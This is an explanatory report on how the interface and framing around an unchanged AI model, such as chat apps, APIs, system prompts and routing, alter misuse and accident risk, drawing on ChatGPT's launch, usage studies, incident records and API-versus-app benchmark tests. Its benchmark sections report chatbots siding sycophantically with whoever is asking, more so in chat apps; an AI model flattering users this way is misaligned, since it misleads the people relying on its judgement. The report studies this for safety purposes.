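# How changes in interface and framing alter the real-world risk of an AI model whose capability stays the same

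## What an interface change is, and how it can raise risk while the model stays the same

An AI model does harm, or helps someone do harm, only through a product or program that connects it to people. One company may offer the same language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, which answers text with text) to software developers, in a free phone app, through a social media account and inside a program that operates a computer. The network is the same each time, but these products differ in how many people can reach it, how much work a request takes and what people can do with the answer. An interface change, broadly understood, is any change to the product or program around the model that leaves the model itself the same.

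Safety practice has concentrated on the model, with developers typically testing whether its abilities have passed some threshold and adding safeguards if they have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) criticises this habit, arguing that ability is an imperfect proxy for risk. An essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil makes the same objection in its title, *AI safety is not a model property*. A capability threshold that catches stronger models can still miss the risk from a new app built on an old one.

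### One model, several systems

An AI *model* is a trained network with fixed weights, the numbers that training has set. A *system* is the model together with the instructions, filters, search, memory, tools and screen design that the provider has added around it. A tenant who uses AI to write to a landlord about a broken boiler opens a system and never uses the model directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models of different sizes to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in *Recital 97*, under which a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

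The *interface* is the part of the system where requests go in and output comes out, here a text box and a reply. The tenant might also reach the model by another *access route*, such as an advice page that a housing charity has built on the model's API (application programming interface), which lets developers send requests from their own code. The charity would probably write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the user's words and usually hidden from the user, telling the model to act as a patient adviser on tenancy law. Those instructions set the *framing*, which is the role, tone and purpose given to the model and shown to the user.

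*Capability* means what the model can do when someone asks in the best known way. A tenant who types "write angry letter to landlord" gets a generic letter. A tenant who pastes in the lease, gives the dates and asks which clause applies may get something close to a lawyer's draft. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and poor elicitation leaves capability unused. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who skip this work risk underestimating abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings.

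So capability is a somewhat hypothetical quantity, and evaluators have to decide how much effort to allow in eliciting it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tries to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation. Its guidelines separate "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little retraining would remove, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. METR offers this distinction as an informed guess that it has not tested by experiment. The distinction is useful here because an interface can easily create or remove spurious failures but has much less effect on real ones. METR also gives the model good tools before testing it, which leaves open whether an *agent harness* (software that lets a model act in repeated steps with tools, files, accounts and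 memory) counts as interface or as capability.

Small losses in elicitation compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) considers a case with nine settings, including tools, reasoning mode and prompt design. If each setting preserves 90% of what the model could do, and the losses are independent, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor call independence a simplification, because a good choice on one setting can make up for a bad one on another. The example still shows how someone using a plain chat window can get far less capability from a model than a specialist would measure.

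### What an interface change can alter

Some interface changes alter who can use a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that publishing a model is not enough to make it usable. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 3.1 405B model, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. Through a hosted API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output. Hosted web interfaces typically offered some free use to anyone with a browser. Changes can also reduce access. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, an earlier language model, within three days, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

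Other changes alter *friction*, meaning the time, money, skill and number of steps needed to get an output. Solaiman and colleagues observe that well-designed interfaces have made AI much easier to use for people outside the field, including malicious users with little technical skill. But the cost of producing output in bulk can deter some of these malicious users.

An interface can also show users which details to include. If the charity's page has boxes for the lease and the dates, the tenant no longer needs to know that these details matter, and ordinary users come closer to using the model's full capability. A new system prompt instead changes the instructions around every request at once, and users may notice only that the answers have a different slant.

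An interface change can also alter where the output goes. The letter might appear on a screen for the tenant to read, or the system might email it to the landlord before the tenant has read it, or post it in public under the landlord's name. Distribution matters a great deal for some harms. Solaiman and colleagues point out that distribution limits the effect of AI-generated disinformation.

### A formula for deliberate misuse

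Product launches often combine several of these changes, and it helps to have a way of keeping their effects apart. For deliberate misuse a simple account is:

expected harm = people with access × attempt rate × chance of success × harm per success

The *attempt rate* is the share of people with access who try a given harmful use in a given period. Risk analysts use similar formulas. Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two factors into the total number of attempts, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The subtraction matters because some people would have succeeded with a search engine. The remainder reflects *uplift*, how much better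 people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use.

Capability affects risk mainly through the chance of success, because it sets a ceiling on how much the model can help. The interface affects every factor in the risk, including how close users come to that ceiling. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes "lowering the barrier to misuse" from "raising the ceiling".

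The number of attempts doesn't depend only on the interface. A more capable model can attract more attempts, for instance by making an existing kind of attack cheaper, and *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) names cost reduction as a reason for financially motivated attackers to adopt AI. In the risk models that Murray and colleagues built, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. Their estimates come from human experts and from language models standing in for experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the pattern is still a reason not to attribute attempts entirely to the interface and success entirely to the model.

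The effort required affects whether people succeed as well as whether they try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models novices who try to synthesise a dangerous pathogen, and makes the chance of success depend on how much time a person puts in. In such a model, an interface that saves time on each request can help the same person get further in the same number of weeks. But the paper's calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out anyone who would try only because the tool was easier to use.

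As an illustration, suppose a million people have access to a model, 0.01% of them attempt some harmful use in a year, and half of the attempts succeed. That makes 100 attempts and 50 harms, none of which would have happened without the model. Suppose a redesign then multiplies attempts by 14, the same factor by which images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, rose on the platform X. If half the attempts still succeed, harms rise from 50 to 700. If the company had instead kept the interface and made the model perfect at the task, all 100 attempts would have succeeded, causing 100 harms.

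Starting from a success rate of 1%, the comparison comes out the other way.

| | Success starts at 50% | Success starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harms at the start | 50 | 1 |
| 14 times as many attempts | 700 | 14 |
| More capable model | 100 (success rises to 100%) | 50 (success rises to 50%) |

Changes in interface matter more than gains in capability when attempts are already likely to succeed, and less when success is rare. Because a probability cannot exceed one, better capability can multiply the number of harms by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the current probability that an attempt succeeds. That limit is 2 when *p* is 50% and 100 when *p* is 1%. A 14-fold rise in attempts therefore outweighs any possible gain in the success rate when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%.

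Two assumptions here are questionable. The first is that newcomers succeed as often as the people who were already trying. An easier tool probably draws in more casual users, who give up sooner. If the 1,300 extra attempts in the first case succeeded only 10% of the time, total harms would be 180 instead of 700, which is still more than perfect capability would produce. The second assumption is that harm per success stays the same. A stronger model may make worse outcomes possible, and severity isn't capped at one as the success rate is. This strengthens the case for watching capability when harms are rare and very severe.

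Accidental harm needs a different version, because nobody is attempting anything:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × harm per error

A better model usually lowers the error rate, while a more convenient interface raises the number of uses. If a new model halves the error rate and a new app doubles the uses, the expected harm stays the same even though each answer is more reliable. The interface can also raise the error rate, by leading users to leave out facts the model needs, or raise the harm from each error, by removing the step where a person reads the answer before acting on it.

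### What a clean comparison needs

Writing these formulas is much easier than finding values for them. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for how a company releases a model, which is the number that would come closest to expressing the effect of an access route. Access through a public API counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and freely downloadable weights can count as more, since anyone can copy and modify them. They describe all of their values as illustrative and say that their evidence is weakest on release conditions.

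A clean comparison needs the same model before and after a single change, and a count of harms in each period. It also needs a denominator, such as the number of users, which is easy to neglect. Suppose reports of some misuse rise from 50 to 700 in the month after a redesign. If the number of users also rose from one million to 14 million, the attempt rate may not have changed. If there are still a million users, people are trying more often or succeeding more often, and only a count of attempts can show which. Usually only the provider has that count. Public data are limited even on the harms themselves. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

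Researchers can avoid some of this by randomly assigning people to one of two interfaces for the same model and comparing the results. But people vary, and CSET lists testers' expertise, experience and even mood on the day among the things that make it harder to identify cause and effect.

Keeping the model the same is also difficult. Solaiman and colleagues note that the models behind hosted interfaces and APIs can change without notice, and that an interface may conceal filters between the user and the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities because of compressed weights, software bugs or faulty configuration, and that overall scores may not reveal the difference. The network therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider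 and the settings. Published research often omits such details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited gave the date of testing, and that 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Without a date, a reader cannot rule out that two papers naming the same product tested different models.

Publicity is another confounder, because news coverage of a feature leads curious people to try it and journalists and researchers to look for abuse, so attempts rise and a larger share of the harm gets counted. A price cut is itself an interface change, because having to pay is a form of friction. But if a company makes an app free on the day it adds a new button, the figures will not show which change brought people in.

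Retraining that coincides with a new interface is probably the hardest confounder to remove. Developers keep training models after the first release, and METR (2024) separately measured how OpenAI's later training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 affected their performance on a set of moderately easy agent tasks. When a retrained model and a redesigned product are released together, a before-and-after count combines the two effects. Separating them requires running the old model in the new interface and the new model in the old one, which outsiders can do only while the provider keeps both versions available.

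## ChatGPT's launch, and what usage and incident records show

OpenAI changed both the interface and the model when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It put a chat window on a kind of language model that it had been selling for more than two years, and it retrained the model for the release. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. People often cite it as proof that an interface can matter more than a model, but it takes some work to find out how much of the growth came from the chat window.

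### What people could already use

OpenAI opened its API to selected developers in June 2020, with GPT-3 as the main model. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and OpenAI was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). New developers had to join a waitlist until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI removed it for those in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

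People could try the model without writing code, because an API account came with the Playground, a web page with a text box and a Submit button. In June 2022 the programmer Simon Willison asked people on Twitter whether they had tried GPT-3, and the most common answer was that they didn't know how. Willison (2022) explained in *How to use the GPT-3 language model* that signing up took an email address and a phone number, and that new accounts got $18 of free credit. He suspected that the name had put people off, since "OpenAI API" sounds like something for engineers. People who followed the subject could miss the Playground too. A week after ChatGPT's launch, Winters (2022) told readers of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *The Playground is Open* that OpenAI had just made it available to the general public, but it had already been open for a year.

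ChatGPT removed less friction than people often assume. It was a free web page that looked like a messaging app and ran a model trained for conversation. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the product a research preview and hoped that an "accessible interface" would bring in feedback. The company had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) from one in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022.

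Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for "10 months or something" before the launch, and that he had expected someone else to build a chat product on it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, likewise said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

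OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its model trained to follow written instructions, in late January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's launch post calls ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, so Altman was probably describing a close relative of the model in the app. ChatGPT's own model reached the API only on 1 March 2023, according to the timeline in Thompson (2022), *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, a guide that its author has kept updating. Until then, developers using the API had only the older models for three months after the launch.

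### Five days against two years

The usual measure of the interface's effect is that GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million sign-ups and ChatGPT took five days. Both figures come from tweets by Altman. On 5 December 2022 he announced that ChatGPT, launched the previous Wednesday, had crossed a million users. *ChatGPT launched on Wednesday already crosses 1 million users!* (The Tech Outlook, 2022) reproduces the tweet. The GPT-3 figure, "~24 months", comes from a tweet of 22 June 2022 quoted by Thompson. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found no other source for ChatGPT's first million and pointed out that Altman had a product to promote, though it saw no strong reason to doubt him. Altman also counted sign-ups for GPT-3 but users for ChatGPT.

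By these figures, ChatGPT grew nearly 150 times as fast as the API. The comparison is skewed against the API because OpenAI staggered access to GPT-3, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records* (2022) noted at the time. A waitlist covered the first 17 of the API's 24 months. Even if we count only the seven months after the waitlist ended and assume that nobody had signed up before then, ChatGPT grew more than 40 times as fast. By January 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to Similarweb data that Time published.

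OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's popularity, even after testing the finished product. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that the company had about 200 people testing ChatGPT before release and had to pay them to use it. Staff were comparing it with GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, and saw only its flaws. According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn before changing its mind in November. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, remembered the private test more favorably, but OpenAI would still have had very little evidence for predicting the number of attempts at misuse.

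New capabilities can also attract users. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and Altman reported a million new users in a single hour (Engadget, *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, 2025). ChatGPT was already famous by then, so this launch is not really comparable to ChatGPT's own. Still, the chat window had been there for more than two years, and people rushed in because they could make something new with it.

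### Whether only the interface changed

The training clearly mattered. Altman said in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025) that GPT-3 had been "terrible at chat", although people loved talking to it in the Playground anyway. OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI trained it towards the replies they preferred. In an example from the launch post, a user asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

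Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted. Both can be true if the retraining mostly made existing abilities easier to elicit, so that a casual request now got an answer that had previously needed careful wording. Users would experience that as a friendlier interface, but the weights had changed, so ChatGPT is not a clean case of one model in two interfaces.

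Price probably mattered less at first than later. Willison estimated that a GPT-3 query cost single-digit cents, so $18 bought at least 200 queries, and in September 2022 OpenAI cut the price of its largest GPT-3 model by two thirds. Anyone who could sign up could afford to try it. Free access matters more to people who come back every day, or who would never open an account with a billing page.

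On 28 November, two days before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI released a closely related model, text-davinci-003, to developers through its API. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) reported that it wrote more clearly and could handle more complex instructions. The two releases are the closest the episode comes to a controlled comparison, and the model in the free chat window became famous. The comparison would be much stronger with API sign-up figures for the same week, since a smaller surge on the API could have gone unnoticed.

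Before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had discouraged developers from building similar chatbots, although Altman said the company kept trying to persuade them to make a chat product. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply apparently from its staff described open-ended chatbots as a disallowed use. A developer responded by quoting the guidelines, under which a friendship bot with open-ended topics was possible but had to meet a very high bar. Jason Rohrer ran a service for making companion chatbots with GPT-3, and one customer had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. In September 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service or shut it down, Futurism reported.

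OpenAI relaxed its controls shortly before the launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making apps wait for approval on 25 October 2022 and stopped requiring registration on 9 November. OpenAI's own rules therefore partly explain why nobody built a ChatGPT on the API for ten months, and a rival chat interface using the same model might have done well if the company had allowed it.

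In those rules, OpenAI also treated the chat format as a source of risk. Another forum answer, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, rejected open-ended chat because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice. OpenAI allowed the same models to power search and text completion. A developer in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* thought the policy still didn't depend enough on context, since a character in a game could hardly mislead anyone about the real world.

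Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI judged its risk mainly by the underlying model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Testers had found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. The team's view was reasonable for any single answer, and perhaps even pessimistic. ChatGPT had been trained to refuse many requests, and Schulman said that limited tests before launch found it a bit more factual and safe than other models. But the team's reasoning didn't include how many people would use ChatGPT. Agarwal said afterwards that its popularity had made known problems "bubble up and become critical".

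The interface, including its price, seems to be the main reason ChatGPT reached so many people, and the dialogue training seems to have been necessary to keep them, though no experiment separates the two. The growth figures cover only the first factor in the formula for misuse, the number of people with access. They don't measure whether the new users were more or less likely than developers using the API to try something harmful.

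### Who uses which route, and for what

About a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by 2026, according to Brockman. The largest study of how people use it comes from OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Chatterji et al. (2025) ran automated classifiers over about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so they didn't have to read people's messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in a year. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 78% of messages, and programming was a relatively small category. Practical guidance alone accounted for about 29%, and a United Nations University summary gives workout plans and tutoring as examples.

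That study covers one route, while Anthropic's Economic Index covers two routes to its Claude models: the Claude.ai chat app and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a task is for work and how much autonomy the user has given the model. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled usage from 5 to 12 February 2026, and The Decoder (2026) reports that the sample contained one million conversations across both routes.

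Work made up 45% of Claude.ai use, personal matters 42% and coursework 12%, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). API use was more repetitive. The ten most common tasks accounted for 33% of API traffic, up from 28% in August 2025, but only 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% in November. Automated trading and market monitoring, a growing use of the API, largely ran without a human in individual interactions, according to PPC Land (2026).

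These patterns suggest that chat apps and APIs carry different risks. A chat app gets more questions about people's own lives, and someone who gets a bad answer may act on it without consulting anyone. An API customer may run one task thousands of times with nobody reading each output, so a single fault can repeat. Neither company's study tests this, because both classify what people ask for but not what happened next.

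Consumer use also differs between products and can change within months. Personal use and coursework together made up 54% of use on Claude.ai, well below the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, even allowing for different dates and categories. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the personal share on Claude.ai rose by seven percentage points and the coursework share fell by seven. Anthropic attributed these changes to school holidays and an influx of new users after its Super Bowl advertisements.

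The label "API" also identifies how a request reached Anthropic's servers, and only loosely whether it came from a person or a program. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accounts for a growing part of the API traffic, so a person typing requests to it can appear in the API figures. So can a teenager talking to a companion app that another company has built on the API. Since June, Anthropic has grouped ordinary chats with those in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and reported the API separately (Anthropic, 2026).

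### What incident records can and cannot compare

People were misusing OpenAI's API long before ChatGPT launched. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, to which its risk assessments had given less attention.

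According to the same post, OpenAI had early on capped the length of outputs because it thought propagandists would want long articles. A pilot study of longer outputs then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger, and a length cap does not restrict those.

The count of "hundreds of actors" cannot be turned into a useful misuse rate. OpenAI had reported tens of thousands of developers on its platform four months earlier, so the rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, assuming that every actor was a developer and that OpenAI caught them all. That range is too wide for a useful comparison, and a comparison with ChatGPT would also require knowing how many of its users have tried the same things. Later misuse reports from OpenAI and Anthropic consist mostly of case studies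 selected by the companies. Some name the product involved, but selected cases provide no denominator for calculating a rate.

Public incident collections have a different gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI harms. Its entry on the Grok image incident, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), has labels for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task ("content generation"), but not for how users reached the model. A reader can work this out from the summary, which mentions the platform X, but an AI system wrote that summary, and nobody could reliably sort thousands of entries this way. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that also relies heavily on press reports, lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system. When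 these are different companies, the deployer may well have used the model through an API, or it may have downloaded the model's weights.

Incident collections that depend on the press also tend to pick up incidents involving consumer products. ChatGPT's users posted many screenshots on Twitter in its first days, and Leike said that OpenAI learned of some problems because they had gone viral there. The brand is on the screen, and any journalist can open the app and try to reproduce the result. By contrast, a person misled by a shop's chatbot may not know which company's model it uses.

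Providers also see less of what end users do when they reach a model through the API. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach to each request a "safety identifier", a code that lets OpenAI trace abuse to an individual end user. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has argued that AI companies put more safeguards on their own products than they demand of apps built on their APIs. If so, API use, which has fewer reported incidents, may also have weaker protection.

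All this means that a count of incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that anyone records

Suppose a database holds 90 incidents from a chat app and 10 from an API. The table adds invented but plausible values for the other quantities.

| | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Share of harms recorded | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
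| Actual harms | 900 | 1,000 |
| Number of uses | 9 billion | 1 billion |
| Harms per billion uses | 100 | 1,000 |

Under one set of assumed values, the app has nine times as many recorded incidents as the API, but each use of the API is ten times as likely to cause harm. Other values would reverse the result, and we can't tell from the database which values are right. It is also unclear whether a "use" means a person, a conversation or one of a million automated requests from a single customer.

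The public records show that people misuse models through both routes and use them for different kinds of work. They don't show that either route is more dangerous per user or per request. Anthropic is well placed to measure the rate of attempted misuse on each route, because it already samples and classifies transcripts from both. It could also flag requests that break its usage policy and publish the number per million conversations for each route.

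## The same model tested through the API and through the chat app

Researchers can test whether people get worse answers from a chat app than from the API by sending the same questions through both. Usage records can't show this, because the two routes attract different requests. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly with ChatGPT, and found that the route changes the answers. The average change was small, but the change was large on a test of whether models side with whoever is asking.

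### What lies between a user and the model

A question typed into a chat app passes through several layers of software before it reaches the model, and the answer passes through more on the way back. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list nine layers, including the model's weights. Even the text box can alter a request. One app they tested turned long pasted text into a file attachment, so their software had to type the questions instead.

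The app then chooses which version of the model gets the request. This step, called *routing*, may depend on the account, the subscription, an experiment the provider is running, or the question itself. When Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked ChatGPT 50 medical questions, its health mode switched on for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health.

Next the provider adds text that the tenant didn't write. Memory may add facts from earlier chats, and web search may add whole pages. The provider also adds a system prompt, parts of which can be mundane. For example, the Grok 4 prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) includes instructions to direct questions about subscription prices to a web page and not to mention the model's instructions unless the user asks. The tenant's sentence may be a small part of the model's input.

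The provider also sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words and how long the model reasons before answering. Filters may then block or change the answer, and the app adds headings, links and bullet points. A developer using the API starts with much less of this, and has no memory, search or system prompt unless they add them.

Most published tests use the API because a short program can send it thousands of questions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of delusional conversations, notes that chat interfaces are difficult and costly to study. Researchers need software that operates a web browser, and the provider may block that software or forbid it in the terms of service.

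### Nine benchmarks through both routes

Wang and colleagues built such software and tested seven systems between March and May 2026. These were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and two settings of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (Fast and Thinking). They used nine benchmarks, or sets of questions with known answers. Six of the benchmarks normally contain 28,659 questions in total, too many to put through a chat window repeatedly, so the team used 858 that earlier researchers had found most informative.

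The team submitted every question five times through the API and five times through the chat app. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that the model could not be updated between the two routes. The team turned off memory, personalisation and tools. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they asked the model not to search on either route. They removed the formatting from the answers before scoring them all in the same way.

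Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Averaged over the seven systems, about 12.6% of answers were wrong through the API and 15.7% in the app, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

The table gives the average scores of the seven systems on each benchmark, in per cent.

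| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible end to a scenario | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
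| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |

The first five benchmarks measure general ability. BBQ and AITA are the most directly relevant to safety. The two tests of factual reliability also matter for safety, though less directly, because a wrong fact can mislead someone.

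The gap between the API and the app was unusually large on AITA, a benchmark named after a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item has two versions of a story, one in which the forum sided with the poster and one rewritten so that the poster is at fault. A model fails if it tells both posters they did nothing wrong, a form of *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. On average, the systems failed 21% of the items through the API and 33% in the app. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 27% to 56%, the largest gap in the study at 28.4 points. Without AITA, the average difference across the benchmarks would be about 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

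The next largest gaps were both 19 points. One was again on AITA, for Gemini 3 Flash Fast, and the other was on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. A few results were better in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant did about three points better there on HellaSwag and 2.5 points better on BBQ.

Answers were also less consistent in the app. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong, and found 96.9% agreement through the API and 94.8% in the app, a gap of 2.1 points. Most of this gap comes from the two ChatGPT systems, which had gaps of 5.6 and 3.9 points. None of the Claude or Gemini systems had a gap above 1.6 points.

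The route also changed how the systems ranked. The rank correlation between the two routes averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, where 1 means that the seven systems finished in the same order on both routes and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. This average overstates the practical difference, because the systems were nearly tied on some benchmarks. On MMLU the correlation was only 0.11, but all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%, so a buyer who picked the wrong system would lose very little. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

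The near-ties don't explain the low correlation on AITA, which was only 0.50 even though the systems' scores were well apart. GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last of the seven through the API but third in the app, while Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from second to fifth. Someone using API scores to choose the least sycophantic chatbot could be badly misled.

### Trying to reproduce the app

If the app differs from the API only in its visible settings, researchers should be able to copy those settings and get the same answers. Wang and colleagues first tried this with system prompts. Versions of the hidden prompts were public for five of the seven systems, and the team added these to the start of the API requests.

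Consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close enough to the app's 94.8% that the remaining difference could be chance. The accuracy gap barely changed. Wang and colleagues put its average size, ignoring direction, at 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after. A simple average of their detailed results gives smaller figures, 3.8 and 4.2, but the conclusion is the same.

The average hides some large movements on AITA:

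| AITA score (%) | API | API with system prompt | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

Adding the prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to the app's level of sycophancy. It pushed Gemini past the app's level, and it made Claude Opus less sycophantic, even though the app was more sycophantic than the API. Instructions alone can change how much a model flatters its users, here by as much as 30 points. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might still account for much of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap, was not among the five systems tested with these prompts.

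The team also varied the API's settings for randomness and amount of reasoning, using four models. Changing the randomness made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing the amount of reasoning made a measurable difference in one of eight, where GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points. To save money, the team ran these tests only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps between the API and the chat app were already fairly small. The settings might matter more on AITA or WinoGrande.

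On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 scored 85% through the API even with its reasoning switched off, ten points more than the Thinking version scored in the app. So even if the app allows less time for reasoning, that alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 75%.

### Whether the gap is as large as a model upgrade

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues suggest that switching from the API to the app can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. They base this on the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off, both tested through the API.

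The comparison holds for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which lost 4.6 points in the app, but not for GPT 5.3 Instant, which lost 2.4. The Claude and Gemini systems also all lost less than 4.5 points, though the study has no pair of successive versions to compare them with.

The 4.5-point difference between versions is the average size of the differences, whether up or down, so it doesn't measure progress either. The newer model scored 1.3 points lower overall, doing worse on eight of the nine benchmarks and 14 points better on AITA. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap between the API and the app was larger than the difference between versions on only four of the nine benchmarks. It would be more accurate to say that, for one system, switching between the API and the app changed scores about as much as switching between two closely related models.

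### Adding web search

Wang and colleagues switched web search off, although many people use chat apps with it on. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat app, with search off and on in each. Their 401 prompts came from BBQ and from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on seven safety topics. They ran each prompt three times in each of the four conditions and collected all 4,812 responses within a week. They used ChatGPT without logging in, so memory and account settings could not affect the responses, but they did not try to match the system prompts between the API and the app.

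| | API, search off | App, search off | API, search on | App, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: correct answers (%) | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench: correct answers (%) | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |
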